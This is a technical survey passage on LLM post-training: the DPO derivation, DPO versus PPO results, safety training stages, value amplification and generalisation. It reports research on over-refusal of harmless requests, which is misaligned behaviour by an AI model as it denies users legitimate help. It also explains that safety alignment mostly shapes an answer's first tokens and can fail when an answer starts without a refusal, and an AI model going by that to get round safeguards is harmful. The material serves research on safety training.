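DPO removes the most. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it from the same objective that PPO pursues, without InstructGPT's optional pretraining term. For one prompt $x$, the aim is to find the policy $\pi$ that maximises

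$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over the policy's answers and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model. Now define a new policy, using the same reweighting as in the bandit example:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

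Dividing by $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward, divided by $\beta$, in terms of this policy:

$$\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} = \log\pi^*(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x) + \log Z(x)$$

Substituting this expression into the objective cancels the reference model and leaves

$$\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big)$$

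The first term does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two policies match, so $\pi^*$ is the best possible policy.

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, because it sums over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels. Putting the difference into the reward model's loss, with the policy in training $\pi_\phi$ in place of $\pi^*$, gives

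$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(h_w - h_l)\big)\big], \qquad h_i = \log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)}$$

where $i$ is $w$ for the preferred answer and $l$ for the rejected one.

At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one. With $\beta = 0.1$, the difference is $0.1 \times (0.69 + 0.69) = 0.14$, the predicted preference is 0.53, and the loss is 0.63. Pairs that the policy still orders wrongly get the largest updates. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

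### Where DPO and RLHF part ways

DPO's derivation guarantees the same result as RLHF only if training reaches the exact optimum and the preference pairs determine how all plausible answers compare. With fewer pairs, DPO can make bad answers more likely. The loss for each pair depends only on its two answers, and it falls even if both become less likely, provided the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor. The lost probability goes to other answers, whose quality the loss doesn't measure.

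*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu et al., 2024) gives an example with three possible answers. The reference model writes the first and second equally often and never writes the third. In the only training pair, the first answer is preferred to the second. The DPO loss reaches its minimum whenever the second answer's probability is zero, so a policy that writes the first answer 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time minimises it. PPO's objective rules that policy out because the optimal policy, $\pi^*$, multiplies each answer's reference probability by some factor, which leaves the third answer's probability at zero.

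Real language models never assign exactly zero probability to an answer, which weakens the example. If the third answer were rare instead, a reward model that wasn't trained on it might score it too highly, and the exact optimum of PPO's objective could then favour it too. PPO still differs in practice because it samples answers during training, so the reward model and the KL penalty both act on the answers the policy currently generates.

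The experiments by Xu and colleagues show how much this can matter. Their iterative version of DPO builds new pairs from the model's own answers, labelling conversations with a reward model and programs with test cases. In the table, a separate reward model scores dialogue, and the programming rows show the share of problems solved.

| Test | SFT | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
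| Dialogue, Llama 2 7B | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| Safe answers, Llama 2 7B | 41.6% | 55.4% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Introductory programming, Code Llama 34B | 38.6% | – | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| Competition programming, Code Llama 34B | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

DPO did poorly on safety largely because the preference pairs contained answers unlike those of the SFT model, which had learned from general instructions. Further SFT on the safe answers in the preference dataset raised DPO's safety rate to 71.8%, and four rounds of iterative DPO from there raised it to 99.9%. The iterative models were still much less helpful than the PPO model.

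The programming results are harder to explain this way. In the competition test, a model trained with ordinary DPO on other people's correct and incorrect programs wrote meaningless fragments. But iterative DPO also did worse than SFT, even with nearly perfect labels on the model's own programs. Some unfamiliar data remained, though, because when the model failed every attempt at an introductory problem, the pair included a correct program from the dataset.

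PPO needed careful tuning to beat simpler methods. With batches of 64, it solved only 18.0% of the introductory problems, less than half the SFT model's rate. Rescaling the advantages raised this to 38.1%, then larger batches to 42.3%, and finally slowly updating the reference model to 44.4%. On dialogue, the same three changes raised the reward only from 0.706 to 0.718.

Published comparisons disagree partly because how well PPO appears to perform depends heavily on who tuned it, more so on hard problems than in conversation. When GPT-4 compared the dialogue answers, it preferred PPO to DPO 42% of the time and DPO to PPO 30% of the time, and called the rest ties. In AlpacaFarm's simulation, which replaces crowdworkers with AI models, PPO and DPO both scored 46.8%. PPO's average lead in Ivison and colleagues' comparison was also small.

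### Does the choice of DPO variant matter?

Researchers have published dozens of alternatives to DPO's loss, usually with results that favour the new one. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) reports about 240 training runs, all done in one codebase to compare the methods fairly. The main comparison used Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes, trained on GSM8K's school arithmetic problems. SFT used the correct solutions, and the preference methods used pairs built from the models' own attempts. IPO and KTO change the shape of DPO's loss. SimPO drops the reference model and divides each answer's log-probability by the answer's length.

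| GSM8K accuracy | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6% | 31.2% | 10.7% | 75.8% |
| SFT | 34.0% | 54.4% | 18.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 14.4% | 83.9% |
| IPO | 34.5% | 52.2% | – | 81.4% |
| KTO | 33.8% | 51.2% | 15.3% | 80.2% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 6.9% | 85.8% |
| GRPO, token-level loss | 32.5% | 58.0% | – | – |

SimPO was the worst of the SFT and preference methods at the three smaller sizes and the best at 7B. Among methods that don't sample during training, SFT was first at 1.5B and 3B but last at 7B. GRPO scored highest of all the methods at 1.5B but took about six times as long as SFT. It was also sensitive to the details of its loss, and two other versions scored 39.6% and 5.2% at that size.

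Much of the reversal at 7B comes from formatting. The scores above count an answer only if it appears in the expected form, but Li also used a looser method that looks for the number anywhere. By that measure, SimPO drops by 4.9 points and SFT gains 3.9, leaving them almost level at about 81% and 80%. Formatting also explains the dip at 3B, where the untrained model scored 62.9% under the looser method.

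A separate experiment compared DPO with 19 other methods on 1.5B-parameter models, with five runs each. None was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points. This is good evidence against large gains from a new loss, but weaker evidence against modest ones. DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, and the significance test corrected for 19 comparisons, so a method with similar variation would have needed a lead of roughly six points to be significantly better. ORPO, which merges SFT and preference training into one loss, led DPO by 4.1 points, but this lead was not significant.

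The choice of method made almost no difference outside the training task. At 1.5B parameters, five methods differed by up to 19.3 points on GSM8K but by only 0.5 on the harder MATH problems. The trained models differed by a similarly small amount on tests of common sense and science.

These results are weak evidence about the InstructGPT recipe. The models had already gone through Qwen's instruction training, so the SFT row measures the effect of further training on arithmetic rather than the effect of first fine-tuning a base model. The experiments included no PPO runs, human preference data or tests of conversation. Each competing method used its published default settings, which may have suited some better than others. The 7B runs used LoRA, while the main runs at smaller sizes trained every weight. LoRA made little difference at 3B, so model size is the more likely cause of the reversal,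 but nobody has tested this with full training at 7B.

### Preferences or the model's own samples?

Unlike SFT, PPO uses preference data and trains on answers the model has just written. Either difference could explain PPO's gains. Researchers call training on fresh answers "online" and training on a fixed set "offline".

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, used DPO for both offline and online training to isolate the effect of fresh answers. They fine-tuned Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. The offline version was trained directly on human comparisons. For the online version, they trained a reward model on the same comparisons, sampled 25 summaries per post from the policy, and paired the highest-scoring one with the lowest-scoring one. Both versions started from the same SFT model and used the same settings and number of updates. Online training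 won by 10 to 12 percentage points with GPT-4o as the judge, and the gap stayed about the same when they used only a fraction of the comparisons.

This is puzzling because the online version used no human information beyond the comparisons that trained its reward model. Swamy and colleagues proved that the two methods lead to the same policy if reward models and policies can represent the same preferences and training finds the exact optimum.

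Nearly tripling the data with new prompts barely raised the win rate, so the number of samples doesn't explain the difference. A better KL penalty doesn't explain it either, because both versions used the same one. However, an ordinary reward model predicted held-out human choices better than the reward implied by a DPO policy, even with the same data and starting model.

Their preferred explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A reward model can learn a simple rule for judging summaries from limited data, and reinforcement learning then needs to search only the policies that do well under that rule. DPO has to learn the harder skill of writing directly from the comparisons. If so, online training should lose its advantage when judging is as hard as writing. Its lead shrank to about one point with two-word summaries, and vanished when the reward was word overlap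 with a human-written summary that the reward model couldn't see.

Neither test settles why online training usually does better, though the advantage itself is better established. A fixed dataset can cover a much larger share of the plausible two-word summaries than of the full-length ones, so better coverage would predict the same result. A reward model that can't see the reference text can't score overlap with it well, so online training would have had a poor reward signal whatever the reason for its usual advantage.

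*RLSR* (Wang, Wong and Belkin, 2025) still trains the model on fresh answers, but its reward comes from the SFT demonstrations instead of preferences. The model writes eight answers to each prompt, and a separate text-embedding model scores each answer by how close its meaning is to the demonstration's. On AlpacaEval, the base model Qwen 2.5 7B scored 21.0% after ordinary SFT, 26.3% after RLSR, and 30.7% after both. All three used the same 100,000 examples, so the model gained something from training on its own answers that it hadn't gained from imitating the demonstrations.

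RLSR used far more compute than SFT and wasn't better at everything. With a different set of demonstrations, the same model scored 65.2% on a programming test after SFT, but 56.7% or 62.8% after RLSR, depending on the embedding model. On competition mathematics, though, SFT lowered the base model's score from 25.0% to 20.0%, while RLSR kept it above 24%.

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) presents PARED, a method that trains a small classifier to tell demonstrations from the model's own answers. PARED then uses GRPO to reward the model for answers that look like demonstrations, and keeps retraining the classifier as the model improves. The table shows win rates against each model's original instruction-tuned version, as scored by one AI judge.

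| Model and data | SFT | PARED alone | SFT, then PARED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B, 4,000 demonstrations | 79.0% | 72.1% | 85.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, 500 demonstrations | 57.9% | 64.6% | 65.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B, 4,000 demonstrations | 50.1% | 51.7% | 61.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, 4,000 demonstrations on UltraFeedback prompts | 56.1% | 71.7% | 66.6% |

Adding PARED after SFT helped in every case, though SFT alone beat PARED alone in the first row. Retraining the classifier was essential in the 4,000-demonstration Qwen run that began with SFT. With a fixed classifier, the model learned to write longer answers, which scored higher. Its average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, and its win rate was only 58.1%.

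PARED does not isolate the effect of demonstrations, however, because its classifier's only inputs are eight features of each answer, including ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness from a larger Gemma model. Rewarding the Gemma policy directly for those two ratings after SFT gave a win rate of 75.9%, compared with PARED's 61.8%. For Gemma, the larger model's ratings may therefore have mattered more than the demonstrations. For Qwen with 4,000 demonstrations on the first set of prompts, the same direct reward after SFT gave 73.8%, lower than SFT alone, so in that case the demonstrations contributed something the ratings did not.

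## Which stage makes models less harmful?

Models usually learn to refuse harmful requests during SFT, sometimes from only a few hundred examples. Preference training seems better at teaching a model which requests it should not refuse, though there is less evidence for this. As developers normally run them, both stages mainly change how a model begins its answer to a harmful request.

### Four meanings of "safer"

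"Safer" can mean at least four things, and a useless model could score perfectly on a test of any one of them.

| What "safer" means | A useless model that would pass |
|---|---|
| Writes less toxic text | One that writes almost nothing |
| Refuses harmful requests | One that refuses everything |
| Answers harmless requests | One that refuses nothing |
| Favours no group's values | One that picks its answers at random |

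A training stage can improve a model in one way and make it worse in another. Training on refusals pushes a model towards refusing everything, while training for helpfulness pushes it towards complying, even with harmful requests. After PPO, for example, InstructGPT became more toxic when asked to be offensive.

The opinions a model expresses are also a poor guide to what it will do. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) found that a LLaMA model with no safety training gave safe answers when asked whether it agreed with hateful claims, but produced unsafe text when told to argue for such claims.

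### Llama 2's safety training

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, is the fullest public account of safety training by stage. For SFT, annotators wrote prompts designed to provoke unsafe answers, then wrote a safe and helpful answer to each. Meta stopped after a few thousand of these demonstrations because the model was already writing safe answers, often more detailed than the average annotator's.

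It then switched to preference data. Annotators wrote more provocative prompts and chose the safer of two answers from the model. In 35% of these pairs both answers were unsafe, so the label showed only which was less bad. This is one reason to start with SFT, so that the model produces some safe answers for annotators to prefer.

Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because the two aims conflict. An explanation of how Ponzi schemes work, for instance, scored 0.98 for helpfulness and 0.21 for safety. A refusal to help a user sell cars that don't run scored 0.20 and 0.95. For PPO, Meta combined the helpfulness score $R_h$ and the safety score $R_s$ with a simple rule:

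$$R(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_s(x,y) & \text{if prompt } x \text{ carries a safety tag, or } R_s(x,y) < 0.15 \\ R_h(x,y) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Under this rule, the Ponzi explanation scores 0.98 if the prompt has no safety tag and 0.21 if it has one, before the rescaling Meta applied for training. So the boundary between helping and refusing depends partly on which prompts Meta tagged. For untagged prompts, the rule relies on the 0.15 threshold to catch unsafe answers. On Meta's safety test set, the threshold flagged only 55% of the unsafe answers, though 89% of the answers it flagged were unsafe.

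Up to the fourth version of the model, Meta's RLHF consisted of rejection sampling alone. After that, Meta ran PPO on the rejection-sampled model. Only the 70B model generated samples for rejection sampling, and Meta trained the smaller models on its best answers.

Meta's last technique was context distillation. Anthropic had used sample conversations as the context, but Meta used a short instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" and applied it to provocative prompts. This helped most where the original answer was poor. Good answers sometimes became vague, so Meta kept the new answer only if the safety reward model scored it higher than the original.

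#### What more safety data did

Meta compared two versions of a model, one trained with provocative prompts during RLHF and one trained without them. Including these prompts raised safety scores and removed many of the worst answers, while helpfulness scores stayed about the same. In one example, an early SFT model wrote a scam email on request, but the final PPO model refused.

In a second experiment, Meta kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed and added between none and all of about 100,000 safety examples. The average safety score rose considerably and the average helpfulness score barely moved. However, false refusals became more common:

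| Prompts | False refusals with the least safety data | False refusals with all of it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | 0.006% (one refusal) | 0.05% (eight refusals) |
| 210 harmless requests that look dangerous | 15% | 27% |

The second group included a request for a recipe for "Christmas crack", a sweet. Among the ordinary prompts, the model trained with all the safety data falsely refused one in which a user called pineapple on pizza "an abomination" and suggested going out for a slice. The model objected to the language. Its reply scored 0.04 for helpfulness, compared with 0.84 for the model with no safety data. Such failures are too rare among ordinary prompts to change an average.

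Meta trained each version from the base model using the SFT procedure, although it describes the experiment as one on data for the RLHF stage. The results therefore show the effect of adding safety data but provide little evidence about reinforcement learning. The safety and helpfulness scores also came from Meta's own reward models.

The finished models did well on other measures. On ToxiGen, a test of hateful text about minority groups, the share of toxic outputs fell from 24.6% for the 70B base model to 0.01% for the chat model. Human raters found violations in about 4% of the 34B chat model's answers to provocative prompts. They found about as few in answers from Falcon 40B, another open model, but gave those answers a much lower average rating. Falcon usually wrote only a sentence or two, so its answers had little room for harmful or useful content. Meta's figures for the finished models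 combine the effects of all the stages, so they don't show how much each contributed.

### How few examples SFT needs

Bianchi and colleagues tested SFT without preference training. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B on 20,000 general instructions from Alpaca, plus 100 to 2,000 safety examples. GPT-3.5 wrote the safe answers, most of which were refusals.

Without safety examples in its training data, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe answers to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions that researchers checked by hand. Adding 100 safety examples helped, and adding 500 to 1,000 made the model much less harmful. The added examples did not reduce its general ability. On AlpacaEval, the model's win rate was 30.2% with no safety examples, 34.2% with 500 and 33.0% with 2,000. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

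The main drawback was over-refusal. The researchers also tested the models on 50 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill weeds. The model trained with 2,000 safety examples was over-cautious on more than half of them, even though those examples were only about 9% of its training data. It had apparently learned to react to words like "kill" as well as to harmful intent. The learning was also narrow in that models whose safety examples were questions ("How do I...?") complied with harmful instructions ("Write a guide to...") more often than models whose safety examples were instructions.

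Refusal also appears early in OLMo, an open model with released checkpoints. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) tested the model at each stage and found that the base model rarely refused a set of harmful prompts, while the SFT model and every later version refused nearly all of them. The prompts were too easy to show whether the stages after SFT improved refusal further.

### Where should refusals stop?

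The argument that SFT is enough rests on these results and on the Tülu 3 recipe, where all seven Llama and OLMo 2 models scored highest on safety tests straight after SFT. A developer who wants fewer false refusals could add demonstrations of helpful answers to harmless prompts that look dangerous. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that their training data had too few of these.

Helpful answers need to be mixed into the SFT data to keep the model from refusing too many harmless prompts. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) fine-tuned five models on refusals alone, and within 30 steps all five were refusing more than 80% of harmless prompts. With a mixture of refusals and helpful answers, the best versions refused about 90–93% of harmful prompts and 14.0–22.6% of harmless ones. The length of training also mattered. On one mixture, the model ALLaM refused 39.9% of harmless prompts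 at step 50 but only 19.5% at step 200, when it still refused more than 92% of harmful ones. So SFT can learn to separate the two kinds of request, but in these experiments it still refused at least one harmless request in eight.

One argument for preference training is that a preference pair, unlike a demonstration, can show the model a needless refusal and label it as the worse answer. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) used such pairs, with answers generated by the model itself, to train Apertus 8B, an open multilingual model that was already instruction-tuned. The table gives the range of changes across the reported comparisons, in percentage points.

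| Apertus 8B | Successful attempts to get harmful answers | Refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Change after safety SFT | −2.6 to −10.2 | −0.8 to +2.9 |
| Further change after DPO | −0.5 to −4.0 | −5.8 to −11.1 |

Here SFT accounted for most of the reduction in harmful answers, and DPO for nearly all of the reduction in over-refusal. This is the clearest evidence for crediting both stages. But the DPO data included needless refusals as bad examples, which SFT cannot use that way, so the data changed along with the method. A fairer test would run SFT on the helpful answers from the same pairs. If over-refusal fell just as much, the improvement would be due to the prompts rather than the comparison between answers.

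Preference training can make a model more or less safe, depending mostly on what the labellers were asked to prefer. DPO on Chatbot Arena votes made Ivison and colleagues' model much less safe, whereas PPO with preferences about safety made nearly all of the answers safe in Xu and colleagues' experiments. Meta used a separate reward model for safety to control this effect.

### The first words of an answer

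A model can refuse nearly every harmful prompt on a test without having changed much. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. Each model began about 96% of its responses with the same one or two stock phrases, such as "I cannot".

The researchers then tested the base models, which had no safety training. When they began each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let the model continue, the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama 2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. Both models had already learned in pretraining that text opening with a refusal rarely goes on to comply. Safety training can therefore give a model an excellent test score just by making such openings more likely.

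The chat models seem to have learned this shortcut. Qi and colleagues compared each chat model's token probabilities with its base model's throughout harmful answers, and the two differed far more in the first few tokens than later on. Chen, Perin and colleagues found that retraining only the last layer of Llama 2 recovered all of the chat model's measured gain in safety, which agrees with this result.

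Neither SFT nor RLHF does much to train a model to abandon a harmful answer it has already begun. People who write demonstrations for SFT don't naturally begin a harmful answer and then change their minds. In RLHF, the reward model scores only what the policy writes. Once the policy reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never writes a harmful beginning, so training rarely penalises one. Meta had suggested that RLHF might make Llama 2 harder to manipulate, but the 7B chat model showed this weakness after both stages.

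The protection can therefore fail when an answer does not begin with a refusal, and further fine-tuning can weaken it, sometimes even when the new data are harmless. Qi and colleagues made models more robust by adding training examples that begin with harmful text and then turn into a refusal. Changes to preference training may help too. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard DPO with a version that trains in stages. Across three models, the staged version suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly overall, and 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens. How far into an answer the protection lasts may therefore depend more on the training examples and their order than on the choice between SFT and preference training.

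### Which stage shapes a model's values?

A model's values are harder to attribute to one stage, because each stage starts from the model the previous one produced. Even pretraining can leave differences that later stages don't remove. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) applied the same SFT and DPO to 1B models that differed only in the last part of pretraining, and still found a small gap in ability between the finished models. The preference method also matters, since Bhatia, Nayak and Kamath (2025) found in *Value Drifts* that different methods produced different values from the same preference data.

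Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tried to separate a stage's own effect from what it inherits from earlier stages. They started with the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B. Their training data came from American opinion surveys, using only questions that the majorities of two groups answered differently. The pairs were Democrats and Republicans, people with more and less education, and evangelical Protestants and everyone else. The researchers varied $p$, the share of training answers that came from the first group, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

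They compared five sequences of training: SFT alone, SFT followed by DPO or GRPO, and SFT followed by both in either order. Every stage before the last used an even mixture, so any lean in the finished model should come mainly from the last stage. If a model gives the first group's answer to $n_1$ questions and the second group's to $n_2$, its agreement score is

$$A = \frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2}$$

and it amplifies the imbalance in its data if $A$ is further from 0.5 than $p$ is, on the same side. Suppose 70% of the training answers are Democratic, and the model then gives 85 Democratic answers and 15 Republican ones. Its agreement score is 0.85, an amplification of 15 points.

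The amplification columns below are averages over all three models and all three pairs of groups. The highest possible average is 25 points. The last column comes from a second experiment, on party politics, which began with 11 versions of each model, trained on mixtures ranging from entirely Republican to entirely Democratic. This column counts the versions that no mixture in the final stage could bring back to an even balance.

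| Sequence | Amplification on trained questions | Amplification on new questions | Versions never rebalanced (Llama, Qwen, OLMo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT (twice in the second experiment) | +15.4 | −5.0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| SFT, DPO | +16.5 | −6.6 | at most 2 each |
| SFT, GRPO | +8.9 | −7.7 | at most 2 each |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | +4.4 | −10.3 | 4, 5, 8 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | +12.9 | −8.8 | 3, 7, 0 |

When asked reworded versions of their training questions, models were usually more one-sided than their data. On new questions they leaned the same way as the data but less strongly, which is why the figures for new questions are negative. Models stayed much closer to the mixture when they wrote out their reasoning before each answer.

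The order of DPO and GRPO matters. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model learns little from GRPO when it is already confident in its answer, because if all eight answers sampled for a question are the same, their rewards hardly differ. DPO makes models more confident, so a GRPO stage that follows it receives a weak signal. This could explain why the sequence ending in DPO and then GRPO amplified least and was so poor at undoing an existing lean.

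SFT looks like the best way to correct a model's values, since a roughly even mixture was enough to rebalance every version, while DPO on an even mixture left most of the original lean in place. But SFT used a learning rate 40 times as high as DPO and GRPO did, which may explain much of its stronger effect. The three-stage sequences also had two rounds of training on one-sided data before the correction, while the others had only one, so the extra training may partly explain why they were harder to correct.

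The ranking by amplification is uncertain too. The agreement score counts only a model's most likely answer, so an answer with 60% probability counts the same as one with 90%. When Liu and colleagues used the full probabilities, amplification fell for every sequence, most of all for SFT. They warn that the order of the sequences may depend on which score is used.

Two models with the same agreement score can differ in how easily their answers change. Among Llama models that ended up evenly balanced after two stages, telling the model that other people gave the opposite answer changed 21% of answers if the first stage had also been balanced, but only 1% to 4% if the first stage had leaned to one side. Each group contained only two to four models, but the difference suggests that testing the finished model can miss some of the first stage's effects.

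Values can also enter a model through SFT data unrelated to opinions. Liu and colleagues had their Llama models answer 5,000 questions from each of three ordinary benchmarks, including GSM8K's arithmetic problems, and fine-tuned smaller models on the answers. For every sequence, benchmark, pair of groups and smaller model, the average result shifted towards the side of the Llama model that wrote the answers.

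## How does each stage affect generalisation, variety and answer length?

Models trained with PPO have usually beaten SFT models on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, but SFT can close much of the gap when its data is varied and plentiful. Both stages make a model's answers less varied, and which stage reduces variety more depends on the model. Preference training also tends to make answers longer, and in some experiments length accounts for most of the measured gain.

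### Quality on unfamiliar inputs

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, tested SFT, best-of-16 and PPO on inputs increasingly unlike the training data. All the main models started from LLaMA 7B. For summarisation, they trained models on OpenAI's dataset of Reddit posts and tested them on Reddit posts and news articles. For instruction following, they ran the released AlpacaFarm models on three test sets: new instructions generated the same way as the training ones, the more varied AlpacaEval prompts, and requests with several linked steps, such as one to summarise the Cold War, explain its outcome and discuss its significance.

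GPT-4 compared each answer with a reference answer. Best-of-16 produced the best summaries of both Reddit posts and news, followed by PPO and then SFT. For instruction following, PPO ranked first, best-of-16 second and SFT last on all three test sets. The preference data therefore helped on unfamiliar inputs too, whether it was used to train the policy or only to choose among the SFT model's answers.

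PPO may lose less quality than SFT when the inputs change, but the evidence for this is less clear. On news articles and AlpacaEval, the win rates of all three methods fell by about the same amount relative to familiar inputs. PPO's drop was much smaller only on the requests with several steps. When GPT-4 compared the models directly, PPO and best-of-16 each led SFT by about 3.5 points more on AlpacaEval than on the familiar instructions, which suggests a small advantage there as well.

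Best-of-16 generalised to news articles because its reward model did. The reward model's accuracy fell only from 75.8% on Reddit summaries to 71.6% on news summaries, and human labellers also agree less often about news. Best-of-16's performance fell about as much as that of the SFT model that wrote its candidates, so the main weakness was in the candidates rather than in how the reward model ranked them.

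Human ratings did not support PPO's advantage over SFT on news. Kirk and colleagues checked GPT-4's judgements by having people rate 25 summaries from each model on each test set. On news, GPT-4 gave PPO a win rate of 24% and SFT 8%, but the human raters gave both 30%. The sample is too small to rule out a real difference.

A second set of experiments used OPT, an older family of open base models, at five sizes from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters. The models trained on one kind of Reddit post, such as short posts, and then summarised another kind. At the largest size, best-of-N again scored highest, followed by PPO and then SFT, this time according to a separate reward model.

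### Does SFT only memorise?

In 2025 Chu and colleagues made the broader claim that SFT memorises while reinforcement learning generalises, which became a slogan. They compared the two on text and image tasks with checkable answers. SFT models did well when the tasks matched their training but often failed when the instructions or images changed. Models trained with reinforcement learning after SFT were more robust.

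Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reproduced the failure on two puzzles and then looked for its cause. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets. In General Points, the player writes an arithmetic expression that makes 24 from four playing cards. During training, the Sokoban commands were always "up", "down", "left" and "right", and every jack, queen and king was worth 10. In the test variants, the prompt gave different rules, such as 1 meaning up or face cards being worth 5. Accuracy on these variants rose briefly during SFT and then, in all but one case, fell to nearly zero.

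In the next test, the prompt asked for numbers, but the scoring program accepted only the original words. The models succeeded about as often as they had on the training task. They could still solve the Sokoban puzzles, but they ignored the part of the prompt that had never varied during training.

Lin and colleagues varied the instructions in the training data. They replaced the four commands with random words in every Sokoban example and used many different values for the face cards. SFT models then followed unseen instructions far better, with little or no loss on the original task. Varied instructions were not enough for harder puzzles, with larger grids or a fifth card, but training on worked reasoning instead of bare answers helped. With both changes, SFT matched or beat reinforcement learning on Sokoban and the card game.

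In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether earlier comparisons had given SFT enough data. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B on competition mathematics and tested it on five mathematics benchmarks and twelve general ones, covering science, planning, languages and other subjects. GRPO raised the mathematics average from 42.7 to 50.9 and the general average from 33.8 to 43.8. The SFT runs used the same problems, each with one correct solution, taken from the larger Qwen3 14B, the GRPO-trained model, or a mixture of the two. The table shows some of the results.

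| Qwen 2.5 7B | Mathematics average | ACPBench (planning) | BBH (varied reasoning) | MMLU-Pro (knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.7 | 23.3 | 10.9 | 9.2 |
| GRPO | 50.9 | 50.1 | 42.9 | 45.7 |
| SFT on the GRPO model's solutions | 51.3 | 58.0 | 33.8 | 19.4 |
| SFT on 70% GRPO model, 30% Qwen3 14B | 51.9 | 53.4 | 37.3 | 21.3 |
| SFT on Qwen3 14B's solutions | 50.3 | 45.3 | 42.1 | 1.1 |

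The source of the solutions hardly mattered in mathematics. Across the twelve general tests, solutions from the GRPO model worked better than those from the larger model, and the 70/30 mixture worked better than either, but GRPO itself still did best.

Some of that lead probably comes from answer format. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so guessing should score around 10%, and a score of 1.1% suggests that the scoring program could not find an answer in most responses. MMLU-Pro contributes three of the ten points that GRPO added to the general average. A model that still gives its answer in the expected format after mathematics training does generalise better in practice, but that is a much smaller achievement than reasoning better about science.

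SFT closed the rest of the gap when it got as much data as GRPO, which had sampled eight solutions to every problem. With about 39,000 correct solutions, as many as GRPO had seen, SFT came just short of GRPO on the general tests. Adding about 98,000 incorrect solutions, to match GRPO's total, brought it level. Incorrect solutions may help because many of their steps are correct. At this size, SFT on a mixture of 90% GRPO solutions and 10% Qwen3 14B solutions did better than GRPO. Larger datasets also contained more of the rarely used solution methods, which the researchers think is why training on them transferred better.

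Both replies undermine the idea that imitation by itself leads to memorising, but they don't show that a developer could skip reinforcement learning. Lin and colleagues took their worked reasoning from a Qwen3 8B model that they had first trained on each puzzle with reinforcement learning, and the best mixtures in the 2026 experiments came mostly from the GRPO model. Reinforcement learning produces many varied attempts in something close to the model's own style, and much of its advantage may therefore come from this data, which SFT can then reuse.

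The dispute also concerns puzzles and mathematics, not conversation. Kirk and colleagues' PPO models learned from preferences, and nobody has repeated that comparison with as many SFT examples as PPO had samples. The larger number of samples could therefore also explain why PPO handled requests with several steps better.

### How much variety each stage removes

A model that always gives much the same answer is fine for summarising but poor for writing stories. The lack of variety also limits best-of-N and further reinforcement learning, which both need answers that differ.

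Kirk and colleagues measured variety within a prompt, by sampling 16 summaries of the same post, and across prompts, by taking one summary of each of 500 posts. They scored each set on how varied its word sequences were, how much the summaries differed in meaning, and how often they contradicted rather than agreed with one another. The table gives the results for OPT 6.7B, where higher scores mean more variety.

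| Measure | Within a prompt: SFT | Within a prompt: PPO | Across prompts: SFT | Across prompts: PPO | Across prompts: best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sequences | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Meaning | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
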